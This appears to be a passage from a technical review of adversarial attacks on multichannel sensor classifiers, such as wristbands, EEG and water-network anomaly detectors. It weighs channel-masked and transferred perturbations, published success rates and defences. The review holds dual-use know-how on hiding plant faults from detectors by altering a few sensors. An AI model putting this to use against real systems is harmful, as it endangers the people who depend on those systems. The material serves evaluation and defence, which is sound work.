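A gradient describes only small changes, so the attacker may instead run the full masked attack on the proxy for each candidate mask. With nine channels, there are 9 masks that open one channel, 84 that open three and 511 in total, which is manageable. With the power-grid classifier's 160 channels, there are 12,720 masks that open just two. For systems of that size, the attacker can open the best single channel, then add whichever channel strengthens the attack most, and so on.

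The search can also start from a successful perturbation and remove parts of it. In *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models* (2022), Shen, Yao and colleagues repeatedly remove the smallest change and repair the attack, querying the target throughout. They remove individual readings, but a transfer-only attacker could remove whole channels in the same way by querying the proxy instead.

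#### At random

Random masks of the same size are the baseline for the other methods. A ranking is useful only if perturbing its top channels does more damage than perturbing a typical random set.

In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the ranking made little difference. With the attack itself unchanged, choosing sensors by gradient gave an average error of 6.13 and choosing them at random gave 5.90. They also compared gradients with the sensors' positions in the road network:

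| Choice of sensors | Error, white-box | Error, with a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.03 | 1.98 |
| Random | 6.15 | 4.24 |
| Best choice by position in the road network | 6.17 | 4.49 |
| By gradient | 6.47 | 4.56 |

The gradient's lead over random choice was 0.32 in both columns, so the proxy's ranking kept its value by that measure. Its lead over the best choice by position fell from 0.30 to 0.08, so an attacker with only a proxy could have done almost as well by choosing sensors by their position on a road map. These figures are based on forecasting errors under a large perturbation budget, half of the normalised range, so their sizes may not carry over to a classifier.

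Liu and colleagues also let the set of attacked sensors change over time, but an attacker who has broken into 32 roadside boxes can't switch to 32 others five minutes later. For the wristband, the evaluator should use one mask for all test windows.

### Testing the proxy's ranking on the target

The damage to the target depends on the target's own weights and on how well the two models' signs match in each channel, but the proxy's channel ranking measures neither of these.

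In the three-channel example, the signs match on 60% of readings overall. Suppose they match on 80% in channel 1, 60% in channel 2 and 40% in channel 3. The transferred shifts are then 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Perturbing channel 1 alone has the same effect as perturbing all three, and perturbing channel 3 alone makes the target more confident in the correct label. If the proxy's own weights are largest in channel 3, its ranking lists channel 3 first, even though that is the worst channel to attack.

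An evaluator can test the ranking as follows:

1. Rank the channels on the proxy, using one set of windows.
2. On a second set, compute a masked perturbation for each channel alone, with the same ε every time.
3. Feed these to the target, rank the channels by transfer rate, and subtract the error rate under equally masked noise.
4. Compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.
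5. Build a mask from the proxy's top channels and compare its transfer rate with those of random masks of the same size.

With nine channels, the correlation must reach about 0.7 to be unlikely by chance. The last step is the more practical test, because two rankings can differ on the weak channels and still match on the strong ones. The evaluator can run all 84 three-channel masks and see where the mask chosen using the proxy falls among them. If it is near the middle, the proxy's ranking has no value against this target.

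Step 2 needs separate windows because the best of many masks looks better than it is on the data used to choose it. Repeating the test with another proxy shows whether the ranking depends on one training run. A transfer-only attacker cannot run these tests and can only check whether several proxies agree.

### Broken relations between channels

Sensors on one body record the same movement, so their channels are correlated. Perturbing only some channels can break that correlation, and a detector can check for this even when every reading is plausible by itself.

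Suppose two channels normally carry the same signal and differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so their mean squared difference is 0.0025. Full-channel FGSM at ε = 0.1, with unrelated signs in the two channels, multiplies it by 9. Attacking only one channel at the same ε multiplies it by 5. But the masked attack in the three-channel example needed an ε of 0.25, which multiplies it by 26.

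An attacker who controls both channels can also preserve the relation between them by changing them together, though this weakens the attack somewhat. An attacker who controls only one can preserve it only by making smaller changes, but the attack already needs larger changes because it is restricted to fewer channels.

*Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples* builds a detector on this kind of inconsistency. Its classifier can work with some inputs missing. The software removes one device at a time by setting its channels to zero and rescaling the rest. Training penalizes a missed true label up to 20 times as heavily as a false extra one, so the classifier learns to give a high probability to every activity that remains possible. If "climbing stairs" scores high with all the devices and low without the ankle device, the software flags the ankle device.

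On MHEALTH recordings with one compromised device, the detector could detect more than 97% of successful attacks while raising false alarms on no more than 6% of clean windows. The paper argues that an attacker can't avoid this check, because an attack has to change the output through the compromised sensors. That holds only if the other devices can rule out the false label. Kurniawan and colleagues found that a model using only the chest device couldn't tell standing from sitting. If the other devices can't separate two activities, the model should rate both as possible, and an attack that swaps one for the other would raise no alarm. The tested attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector.

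### Restricting time steps instead

An attacker can also perturb every channel, but only at some time steps. For a linear classifier with evenly spread weights and a fixed L∞ budget, perturbing a third of the time steps leaves a third of the effect, as perturbing a third of the channels would.

The best-known example is BlackTreeS, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*. It is a query attack that uses the target's scores. It divides the window into large regions, changes each region slightly and measures how far the target's output moves. It keeps the most influential regions and divides them again, repeating this until it reaches single time steps. It then perturbs 20 steps and adds more if the label hasn't changed, up to a maximum of 100.

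The experiments used targeted attacks against five networks on UWave, a gesture dataset with 3 channels and 315 time steps. The detector was an autoencoder that flags any window it reproduces badly.

| Attack on UWave | Success | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM, a query attack on all time steps | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BlackTreeS with random time steps | 27.5% | 49.8% |
| BlackTreeS | 57.5% | 14.3% |
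| Proxy trained on the target's outputs | 10.9% | 99.8% |

The comparison between chosen and random time steps is the most reliable, because both attacks changed the same number of steps and estimated gradients in the same way. Choosing the steps instead of picking them at random doubled the success rate. The comparison with other methods is less reliable. White-box PGD succeeded 41.6% of the time, less often than AutoZOOM, even though PGD uses exact gradients and AutoZOOM estimates them, so the baselines were probably not well tuned. The published algorithm also limits the size of each update but not the total change.

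Ding and colleagues argue that, for the same L2 norm, changing only one value in 50 allows each change to be 50 times as large. By the square-root rule, the factor is √50, or about 7. The total effect on evenly weighted values would then fall to about a seventh, so a sparse attack helps only if the chosen time steps matter far more than average. Randomly chosen steps performed poorly, which is consistent with this.

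Later work gives mixed evidence on whether sparse changes are harder to notice. Gu, Zhong and colleagues change mainly the most distinctive segments to make the attack less visible. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) found sparse attacks easier to detect, using a detector for energy forecasters that compares the forecasts from several thinned-out copies of the input. An attack on 40% of the time steps needed larger changes at each step to do similar damage, and the detector missed 1.0% of these attacks, compared with 1.9% when the attack changed every step. An autoencoder reacts to the total size of the change, while thinning exposes changes that are large and uneven.

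For the wristband, restricting the perturbation to certain channels describes a different attacker from restricting it to certain time steps. A channel mask stays valid wherever the window starts, because a compromised gyroscope remains compromised. The best time steps depend on the movement and on where the target cuts its windows, and a transfer-only attacker disturbing a live signal would have to predict both. An evaluator can combine the two restrictions in one mask with an entry for every reading. Under a fixed L∞ budget, perturbing three of nine channels for a quarter of the window has, on average, one twelfth of the linear effect of perturbing every reading.

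## Success rates when only some sensors can be altered

Most published attacks on a subset of sensors are white-box, so they show how much damage an attacker who knows the target model exactly can do by altering a few channels. Few of the experiments also attack all the channels under the same budget, which would show how much the restriction lowers the success rate. The clearest measurements of that drop come from studies of brain signals.

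### Fewer electrodes, larger changes

In *SAGA*, Feng, Wang and Ding (2021) attacked two networks that classify EEG windows. Their white-box attack uses one mask for the electrodes and another for the time steps, and a reading can change only if both masks allow it. In each round, the attack adjusts the masks to raise the loss, keeps the electrodes and time steps with the largest weights, and then updates the perturbation.

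When the attack could change only 5% of the electrodes at 5% of the time steps, or 0.25% of the readings, it lowered accuracy by an average of 77 percentage points across three datasets. FGSM lowered accuracy by 17 points, and an iterative version by 20, when they changed the same number of electrodes and time steps, chosen at random, under the same limit on the largest change. Most of the attack's advantage over these methods therefore probably came from choosing which electrodes and time steps to change.

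These rates are higher than a real attacker should expect, because the algorithm chooses electrodes separately for each window. The tests also seem to have been small. On one dataset, recorded while people looked at faces, every accuracy is a multiple of 1/34, so the test set may have had only 34 windows.

On the same dataset, Feng and colleagues measured how large the changes had to be for EEGNet, one of the networks, to misclassify every window. They give the largest change as a percentage of the largest reading. The last column of the table is calculated from their 10% result using the linear rule for an L∞ budget, under which each change has to be four times as large if a quarter as many readings can be altered.

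| Electrodes and time steps open | Readings open | Change needed | Change predicted by the linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each | 1.00% | 1.1% | (starting point) |
| 8% of each | 0.64% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 6% of each | 0.36% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 5% of each | 0.25% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 4% of each | 0.16% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| 3% of each | 0.09% | 15% | 12% |
| 2% of each | 0.04% | 42% | 28% |

The rule fits well at 4% and above, although EEGNet is not a linear classifier. Below 4%, the attack needs larger changes than the rule predicts, so an evaluator who extrapolated from a test on many channels would overestimate what an attacker can do with very few. This result comes from one network on one dataset under a white-box attack, and the rule may stop fitting at a different point in other settings.

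An attack on a few channels can also appear stronger than an attack on all of them. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbing BEAMs*, attacked networks that diagnose epilepsy from maps of the brain's electrical power across the scalp. Under the same distortion limit, the best success rate was 0.8 for a sparse attack, which started from a few points, and 0.59 for a dense attack, which changed all of them. A dense attack can make any change that a sparse one can, so the gap must come from how the two attacks search. The dense attack took a single FGSM step, while the sparse one added an evolutionary search, which tries many candidates and keeps the best. The sparse attack also spreads beyond the electrodes it first selects, because it passes any change above the limit on to others.

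These perturbations almost never fooled networks that take raw EEG as input instead of the maps. The highest success rate was 0.01, and a modified attack raised it to 0.64. Perturbations made with a proxy that processes the signal differently from the target could fail in the same way, whichever channels the attacker can alter.

### One sensor group at a time

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (December 2025) reports the most detailed test on wearables. The researchers divided the 23 channels of the MHEALTH recordings into eight sensor groups and attacked one group at a time, with full access to the classifier's weights. For each group and each of the 12 activities, they took up to 50 correctly classified windows and tried to make the classifier label them as that activity. This gave up to 600 attempts per group and up to 4,800 in total.

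| Open sensor group | Channels | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle accelerometer | 3 | 99.83% |
| Wrist accelerometer | 3 | 99.50% |
| Chest accelerometer | 3 | 97.83% |
| Ankle and wrist gyroscopes, attacked separately | 3 each | 96.67% and 99.00% |
| Ankle magnetometer | 3 | 95.50% |
| Chest electrocardiogram (ECG) | 2 | 92.33% |
| Wrist magnetometer | 3 | 91.00% |
| Average of the eight groups | | 96.46% |

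The researchers list the ECG among the more vulnerable sensors in their introduction but rank it as the least vulnerable type in their results. In fact, its attack success rate falls between those of the two magnetometers. Attacks on the ECG succeeded only 8 more times in 600 than attacks on the wrist magnetometer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The attacker also had fewer channels to alter with the ECG, which has two where the other groups have three.

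The success rate depended on the false label the attacker wanted as well as the sensor. Changing the label to climbing stairs, bending the knees or jumping worked every time, whichever sensor the attacker could alter. For sitting and lying down, success ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the sensor. An attacker who wants to set off the wristband's fall alarm needs the label "lying down", so success could depend heavily on which sensor the attacker can alter.

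#### How large were the changes?

The attack begins with momentum PGD at ε = 0.6, on data that the researchers say they scaled to between 0 and 1. This lets an attacker move a reading from the middle of the range to either end. MHEALTH's accelerometers measure up to 6 g in each direction, so if the training data fill that range, each reading can move by as much as 7.2 g. This is a reasonable model of someone who has taken over a sensor and can send false data, but a poor model of a small disturbance from outside.

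The large budget also makes the high success rates less surprising. By the linear rule, altering 3 of 23 channels at ε = 0.6 has the same average effect as altering all 23 at about 0.08, close to the budget of 0.1 used in several of the all-channel tests.

PGD failed in 12.7% of attempts. The Carlini-Wagner attack then succeeded in 72.4% of those cases, which accounts for about nine percentage points of the 96.46% overall success rate. Carlini-Wagner penalises large perturbations but sets no fixed limit on the largest change, so the overall rate doesn't correspond to any single perturbation budget.

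The gain over PGD alone, which succeeded 89.15% of the time, is also hard to interpret, because the researchers list PGD at both ε = 0.6 and ε = 0.2. Even if they measured the 89.15% at 0.6, the hybrid's second stage had no ε limit.

The reported perturbation sizes don't resolve the question. The average L2 norm was 23.1 for the hybrid attack and 24.7 for PGD. Under the stated budget of 0.6 per reading, the norm for three channels over 500 time steps can't exceed 23.2, so PGD's average is impossible unless the researchers measured the norm in other units. They call the hybrid's perturbations stealthy because 23.1 is 1.7% of the data's range, but this comparison is invalid because the norm combines the changes to as many as 1,500 readings and the range applies to a single reading.

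Controlling one sensor was nearly always enough for the attack to succeed against this network at a very large perturbation budget. The researchers didn't attack all 23 channels at once for comparison, so the results don't show how much the restriction lowered the success rate.

#### What "cross-sensor transfer" means here

The researchers also report limited transfer between sensors, with rates of 28–42% between sensors of the same type and about 3% between different types. The rate from the chest accelerometer to the wrist accelerometer, for example, was 34.2%. They trained only one network, so these rates don't measure transfer from a proxy to a target. They seem to have computed a perturbation for one sensor and added it to another sensor's channels. They don't describe the procedure or explain how they fitted a perturbation for two ECG channels onto a sensor with three axes.

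By contrast, Sah and Ghasemzadeh transferred perturbations between networks trained on data from different body positions, so the two sets of success rates measure different things and can't be compared.

A low success rate here means the network responds differently to each sensor. It doesn't show that keeping the network secret would help. It also offers little protection against an attacker who gains access to a second sensor, because they can compute a new perturbation for that sensor. The researchers suggest the low rates support using redundant sensors as a defence. To test that, they would need to perturb one sensor in networks with different numbers of redundant sensors and compare the success rates.

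### An attacker who sees one device

In the 2025 study, the attacker could read every channel. Kurniawan and colleagues ran a harder test on the same recordings in 2022, in which the attacker could read and change only the ankle device's 9 of the 23 channels. The attack was again white-box and targeted, and ε was fixed at 0.3 in unstated units. The success rate was the share of attacked time slots in which the target model output the attacker's chosen label.

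The ankle device was a good target for an attacker. A network trained on its data alone recognised at least 88% of the windows of every activity, while the lowest rate for any activity was 53% with the wrist device alone and 48% with the chest device alone. An attacker who controlled the chest device might therefore succeed less often, but Kurniawan and colleagues tested attacks only through the ankle device.

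The perturbation generator trained on real readings from all three devices but received only the ankle readings during the attack. More than half of the attacks succeeded for every pair of true and false labels, and every attempt to turn "raising the arms" into "bending the knees" worked.

They then replaced the real chest and wrist readings with estimates, using estimators trained on data from either five or three people. With three people, the estimates were worse (the squared error for running rose from 20.0 to 35.6) and the attacks succeeded less often. Most attempts to make the classifier label "raising the arms" as "jogging" or "jumping" failed with the three-person estimator, but attempts to make it choose "walking" still usually worked.

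The difference seems to depend on which sensors the false label depends on. In the successful attack, the ankle readings contributed most to the label "walking", and the attacker could see and control those readings. When the false label also depended on the chest and wrist readings, the attacker needed accurate estimates of both. Evaluators should report success separately for each false label, because an average could hide a label that the attacker can produce by altering a single device.

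Sensors outside the attacker's control can also limit the damage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested networks that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists with a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both. When they attacked only one sensor, the networks that used both were usually more accurate than a network that used the attacked sensor alone. The benefit was particularly large when the attack could change the whole camera image and the network combined the two inputs in its first layer. These networks are object detectors, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to a wristband classifier.

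### Hiding a fault in a water system

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) has the most complete results broken down by number of sensors altered. The targets are anomaly detectors for water networks, not classifiers that distinguish several activities or events. The attacker has already interfered with the plant, for example by switching a pump on or off, and alters sensor readings to hide the effects.

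The main detector is an autoencoder, which raises an alarm when it reproduces the sensor readings poorly. Erba and colleagues try to prevent true alarms, whereas most of the earlier attacks on anomaly detectors caused false ones. They measure recall, the share of time steps during an attack on the plant that the detector flags, so lower recall is better for the attacker.

They compared three ways of altering the readings:

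- The replay attack sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day.
- The white-box attack finds the sensor that the detector reproduces worst, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the best one. It repeats this until the alarm clears or it runs out of attempts.
- The black-box attack trains its own autoencoder on normal readings intercepted from the plant. It then passes the abnormal readings through this network and sends the output, without ever querying the detector.

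Erba and colleagues limited the number of sensors that could change but not the size of each change. They used a simulated water network with 43 variables and a real testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors. The table shows the detector's recall:

| Sensors the attacker can change | Simulated, replay | Simulated, white-box | Simulated, black-box | Testbed, replay | Testbed, white-box | Testbed, black-box |
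|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| All | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Those on one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On the testbed, the white-box attack reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only 4 of the 82 sensors, almost as large a reduction as when it could alter all of them. This is a best case for the attacker because, for each attack on the plant, Erba and colleagues allowed changes to the sensors that the unrestricted concealment attack had altered most often. A real attacker would have to know these sensors in advance and might need to break into different equipment for each attack.

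The last row covers a more realistic case, in which the attacker can alter only the sensors connected to one controller, as if they had broken into a single substation. The white-box attack again reduced recall to 0.12 on the testbed, and the black-box attack reduced it to 0.36. When the black-box attacker was also limited to reading that controller's sensors, recall was 0.45 on the testbed and 0.39 on the simulated network. Being unable to read the other sensors weakened the attack, as in the ankle experiment, but didn't stop it.

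#### Why replay often fails

When the attacker could alter every sensor, replay matched or beat the white-box attack. When the attacker could alter only some sensors, replay often set off more alarms than leaving the readings unaltered, because old readings from one part of the plant conflicted with live readings from another. Replaying 20 sensors on the simulated network raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.93.

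Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises recall when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, but their results include exceptions. Replaying four sensors on the testbed reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.44, and replaying one controller's sensors on the simulated network reduced it from 0.60 to 0.36. Recall evidently depends on which sensors the attacker controls as well as how many. Sensors on the same controller may measure closely related parts of the process, in which case replaying them together would preserve the relations between them.

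#### The same attack on other detectors

Erba and colleagues also sent the black-box attack's altered readings to two other detectors of the simulated network, a recurrent network (LSTM) and a convolutional network. This tests transfer in a broad sense, since the attacker's autoencoder was trained without any of the three detectors. The table shows recall:

| Sensors changed, of 43 | Autoencoder | LSTM | Convolutional |
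|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| All | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Changing eight sensors worked better than changing 20 against all three detectors. The attacker's autoencoder produces a consistent set of readings for the whole plant, so replacing only some of the live readings can create mismatches with the others. Some groups of altered sensors fit the live readings better than others. Because the pattern is similar for all three detectors, it probably depends more on the plant than on the detector's design.

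Restricting which sensors could be altered hurt the black-box attack more than the white-box attack on the simulated network, but not on the testbed. On the simulated network, both attacks reduced the autoencoder's recall to 0.14 when they could alter every sensor. With ten sensors, the white-box attack reduced it to 0.22 and the black-box attack to 0.35, as expected from the three-channel linear example. On the testbed, the gap in recall between the two attacks was 0.24 with either all sensors or ten, and 0.15 with four. The two attacks also use different methods, so the gap isn't due only to the attacker's knowledge of the detector.

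*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also considers an attacker who controls a fixed subset of a vehicle's sensors and uses the remaining readings as context. The attack learns from ordinary recordings, without a model of the vehicle or its detector. It targets the software that estimates the vehicle's state, such as position and speed, so success is measured by estimation error rather than by wrong labels.

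### Heart recordings and machine health

Success rates for attacks on only some leads of a multi-lead ECG are hard to find. One of the early studies, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), used single-lead recordings like those from a smartwatch, so it could not test such attacks. The MHEALTH test is also a poor substitute, because its chest ECG was one of eight inputs to a classifier that identified activities rather than diagnosing patients.

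*SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) tested transfer between ECG networks using universal perturbations, which are single patterns meant to work on many recordings, and smoothed them over time. These succeeded 82.46% of the time on the network they were computed on and 58.09% of the time on a different one, a ResNet. An ordinary universal attack succeeded only about 16% of the time in the transfer tests.

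A test on a standard 12-lead ECG would also need a different kind of mask. Each limb lead is the difference in voltage between two electrodes, so disturbing one electrode changes several leads at once. The evaluator should therefore apply the mask to electrodes and calculate the leads from their voltages. If the mask let the attack alter one lead alone, the result could be a recording that no set of electrodes would give.

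Machine-health research has concentrated on predicting how long equipment will last, which is a regression task. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked networks that estimate the remaining life of jet engines from NASA's simulated data. Readings from 14 of the 21 sensors varied. They used FGSM and BIM, with ε = 0.3 on normalised data, to perturb the whole multi-sensor series, and the perturbations transferred well between recurrent and convolutional networks.

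*ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for AI agents that schedule maintenance, uses a later attack on the same engine data. That attack, by Basak and colleagues, is a universal perturbation that also transferred between models. Neither result shows how transfer changes when the attacker can alter fewer sensors. The attack on a factory's fault classifier is closer to the wristband's case because its target also assigns labels, but the attacker can alter only one variable throughout.

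### The missing comparison

We found no published experiment on sensor classifiers that cleanly varies both which channels can be altered and which proxy is used. Erba and colleagues come closest on the number of sensors, but they attack anomaly detectors, set no limit on the size of the changes and don't compute perturbations from a proxy's gradients. Liu and colleagues compare white-box and proxy attacks that can alter a tenth of the road sensors, but their target is a traffic forecaster and they make the comparison only for that fraction.

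A controlled test compares a white-box attack with a transferred attack on the same windows and target model, running each once on all channels and once with a mask that restricts it to some of them. All four runs should use the same method and ε, with masked noise of equal size as the baseline. In a hypothetical example, the mask lowers white-box success from 95% to 80% and transferred success from 40% to 10%. The white-box attack loses about a sixth of its success and the transferred attack loses three quarters, a difference that a white-box test alone would not show.

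The evaluator should repeat the transferred attacks with at least one proxy that has a different architecture and was trained on data from different people. The evaluator should also repeat all four attacks with the L2 norm held fixed.

An attacker could alter the wristband's accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer in seven combinations, including all three together. Testing a white-box attack and attacks from two proxies on each combination would take only 21 runs for each method and budget.

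## Deciding which channels to protect

The wristband's owner can also use the success rates for its seven masks to decide which channels to protect. An attacker cannot change a secured channel, so its entry in the channel mask becomes zero. Before paying for protection, the owner can therefore estimate its benefit by rerunning the attack without that channel and seeing how far the success rate falls.

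### From success rates to a choice

Let E be the set of exposed sensor groups, S the groups that the owner secures, and R(A) the success rate when the attacker perturbs the groups in A. The remaining risk is

max R(A), over every A outside S that the attacker could take together.

The formula takes a maximum because a transferred attack doesn't always gain from extra channels. In the water-network tests, for example, altering eight sensors hid a fault better than altering 20. The owner can use the formula as follows:

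1. List the exposed channels, group those that one break-in or one physical cause would reach, and note which groups an attacker could take together.
2. Measure the success rate for each group and each realistic combination, using several proxies and a white-box attack.
3. For each set of groups that the owner could afford to secure, find the highest success rate left to the attacker.
4. Secure the set that leaves the lowest rate for its cost.
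5. Test again on new windows with a proxy that played no part in the choice. If the protection changed the classifier, attack the changed version.

The last step is needed because the chosen set may work only against attacks from the proxies the owner used to choose it, and a real attacker will have a different proxy.

#### An example in which the channels interact

Suppose the wristband's three sensors send their readings to a phone over separate links, and an attacker could take over any or all of the links. These success rates are invented:

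| Secured | Open to the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three sensors | 70% |
| Gyroscope | Accelerometer and magnetometer | 30% |
| Accelerometer | Gyroscope and magnetometer | 56% |
| Magnetometer | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 60% |
| Gyroscope and accelerometer | Magnetometer | 20% |
| Gyroscope and magnetometer | Accelerometer | 22% |
| Accelerometer and magnetometer | Gyroscope | 5% |

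An owner who can secure only one sensor should choose the gyroscope, which cuts the rate from 70% to 30%. If the owner can secure two, they should choose the other two sensors instead, which cuts the rate to 5%. Securing the gyroscope and the better of the other two would leave it at 20%.

The best pair of sensors to protect can leave out the best single sensor if the classifier accepts a false movement only when the gyroscope's rotation readings fit the other sensors' readings. False gyroscope readings then rarely change the label by themselves, but they allow false readings from another sensor to change it. If the sensors' effects added up, in the same proportions in every window, the best pair would always include the best single sensor.

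The choice also depends on how many links the attacker can take over. If the attacker can take over only one, securing the gyroscope doesn't help, because they would choose the accelerometer and succeed 22% of the time either way.

The owner should therefore compare whole sets of sensors instead of adding one at a time. This is easy for three sensors and still possible for the power-grid classifier, whose 40 measurement units form 780 pairs.

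### Authenticating, duplicating or removing a sensor

With authentication, a sensor uses a secret key to compute a code for each reading, and the receiver rejects any reading whose code doesn't match. This sets the mask entries to zero for an attacker who alters readings on the link. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the sensor and its key, or one who uses a magnet, because the sensor attaches a valid code to the false field it measures.

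Redundant sensors can compensate for falsified ones, within limits. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) reviews the theory for systems that follow known equations. If an attacker falsifies up to s sensors, software can recover the system's true state only if the readings would still determine that state after any 2s sensors were removed. For instance, if two thermometers disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong, but a third makes it possible to identify the wrong one. Recovery is impossible once the attacker controls more than half of the sensors. Extra magnetometers on the same wrist would add little protection, since one magnet would disturb them all.

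*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) tests software that finds the attacked sensors and discards their data. In the cases tested, its estimates matched, to two decimal places, those of a system that was told which sensors had been attacked. That result assumes the attacker doesn't know about the software, and the paper adds processing for attackers who do.

Removing a channel from the classifier prevents any attacker from using it, but can reduce accuracy. In the camera and LiDAR tests by Wang and colleagues, a detector that used both sensors scored 0.361 on clean driving scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 11% lower with only the camera (0.322) and 34% lower with only the LiDAR (0.238). Removing a sensor can also make the remaining one easier to attack, because the detectors that used both were usually more robust to an attack on one.

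An owner who wants to switch off a sensor only when it looks suspicious can train the classifier with sensor dropout. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes this method, which removes sensors at random during training so that the network learns to work without them. The owner still needs a separate way to recognise false readings.

### Checking channels against one another

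Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, built such a check into the classifier. Their networks take three inputs, such as video, motion and sound. An extra network estimates the probability that each input is inconsistent with the other two, and the probability that all three agree. Four small networks then combine the inputs. One uses all three, and each of the others leaves out a different input. The classifier weights their results by the estimated probabilities, so if the extra network estimates a 90% probability that the sound is inconsistent, the network that leaves out sound gets 90% of the weight.

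The attackers in the tests knew about this defence and could compute gradients through it. Yang and colleagues still report robustness gains over earlier methods, of 7.8–25.2% for action recognition, 19.7–48.2% for object detection and 1.6–6.7% for sentiment analysis, with no loss of performance on clean data. But the design assumes that only one input is false. An attacker who controls the wristband's gyroscope and accelerometer could make the untouched magnetometer look like the false input.

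A separate detector also has to avoid false alarms. In one test, the energy-forecasting detector in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* had a threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, but it rejected 5.8%. At that rate, the wristband would raise about 160 false alarms an hour if it classified a new window every 1.28 seconds.

### Training on masked perturbations

Adversarial training can use the attacker's channel mask too. Each training step computes a perturbation of the open channels that raises the loss, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower it:

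min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + m ⊙ δ), y) ].

Here m is the mask, and E is the average over the training windows. Training only on the channels that the owner can't secure can backfire when those channels all come from one sensor.

When Wang and colleagues trained the combined detector against attacks on the whole camera image, its clean score fell from 0.361 to 0.200. It also became less robust to attacks on the LiDAR and to all but the strongest attacks on the camera. Restricting the training attacks to the areas around cars did less harm, so a realistic mask is better than a broad one. Training against attacks on both sensors together helped only slightly. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, still cites the lost robustness to attacks on the other sensor as a reason to train on several channels.

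Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, found a similar problem in a network that judges sentiment from video, sound and text. They compared three ways of training it, using four fast versions of adversarial training. The table shows the share of samples that the network classified correctly both before and after a white-box PGD attack:

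| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on all inputs | 55.8% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Attacks on the most vulnerable input only | 51.9% | 60.0% | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| Attacks on all inputs, with a penalty on gradients | 68.5% | 68.6% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

Training with attacks on only the most vulnerable input did worse than training with attacks on all inputs in three of the four cases. The best method attacked all inputs and added a penalty proportional to the length of each input's loss gradient, so the inputs with the largest gradients received the most correction.

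These attacks changed features that the network had already extracted from each input, and a sensor attacker can't change those features directly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the inputs themselves, under a different budget, the method with the penalty scored only 9.6% to 53.7%. The owner of a sensor system should therefore train and test on perturbations of the raw signal.

The CERN results are closer to the wristband's case because the target is also a time-series classifier. The further training that made it more robust also raised its clean accuracy from 93.9% to 94.3%. Fink and colleagues found that further training worked better than adversarial training from scratch.

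Adversarial training can also require a lot of computation. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) uses 128 single-channel datasets to compare it with a defence that needs less computation. This defence averages the outputs of six networks, five of which add noise to the signal, blank out parts of it or smooth it.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under white-box PGD | Training time |
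|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 43.7% | 1 |
| PGD adversarial training | 80.7% | 53.8% | 22 |
| Six networks | 83.9% | 55.9% | 6.5 |

The six networks may be less robust than they appear. Han attributes the benefit partly to random changes disrupting the attacker's gradients, but an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. None of the six attacks compared is designed to do this.

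### Choosing or varying the deployed model

Some network designs are more robust than others on a given kind of data, but testing them all takes time. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing this testing by using records of how 14 designs performed on earlier datasets under seven attacks.

When new data arrive, ReLATE+ checks the signal's frequencies for signs of an attack, predicts which of two families the attack belongs to, and finds the most similar earlier dataset. It then trains only the three designs that did best on that dataset and deploys the best of them. An earlier version, *ReLATE* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), had no detection step and assumed the owner knew the type of attack.

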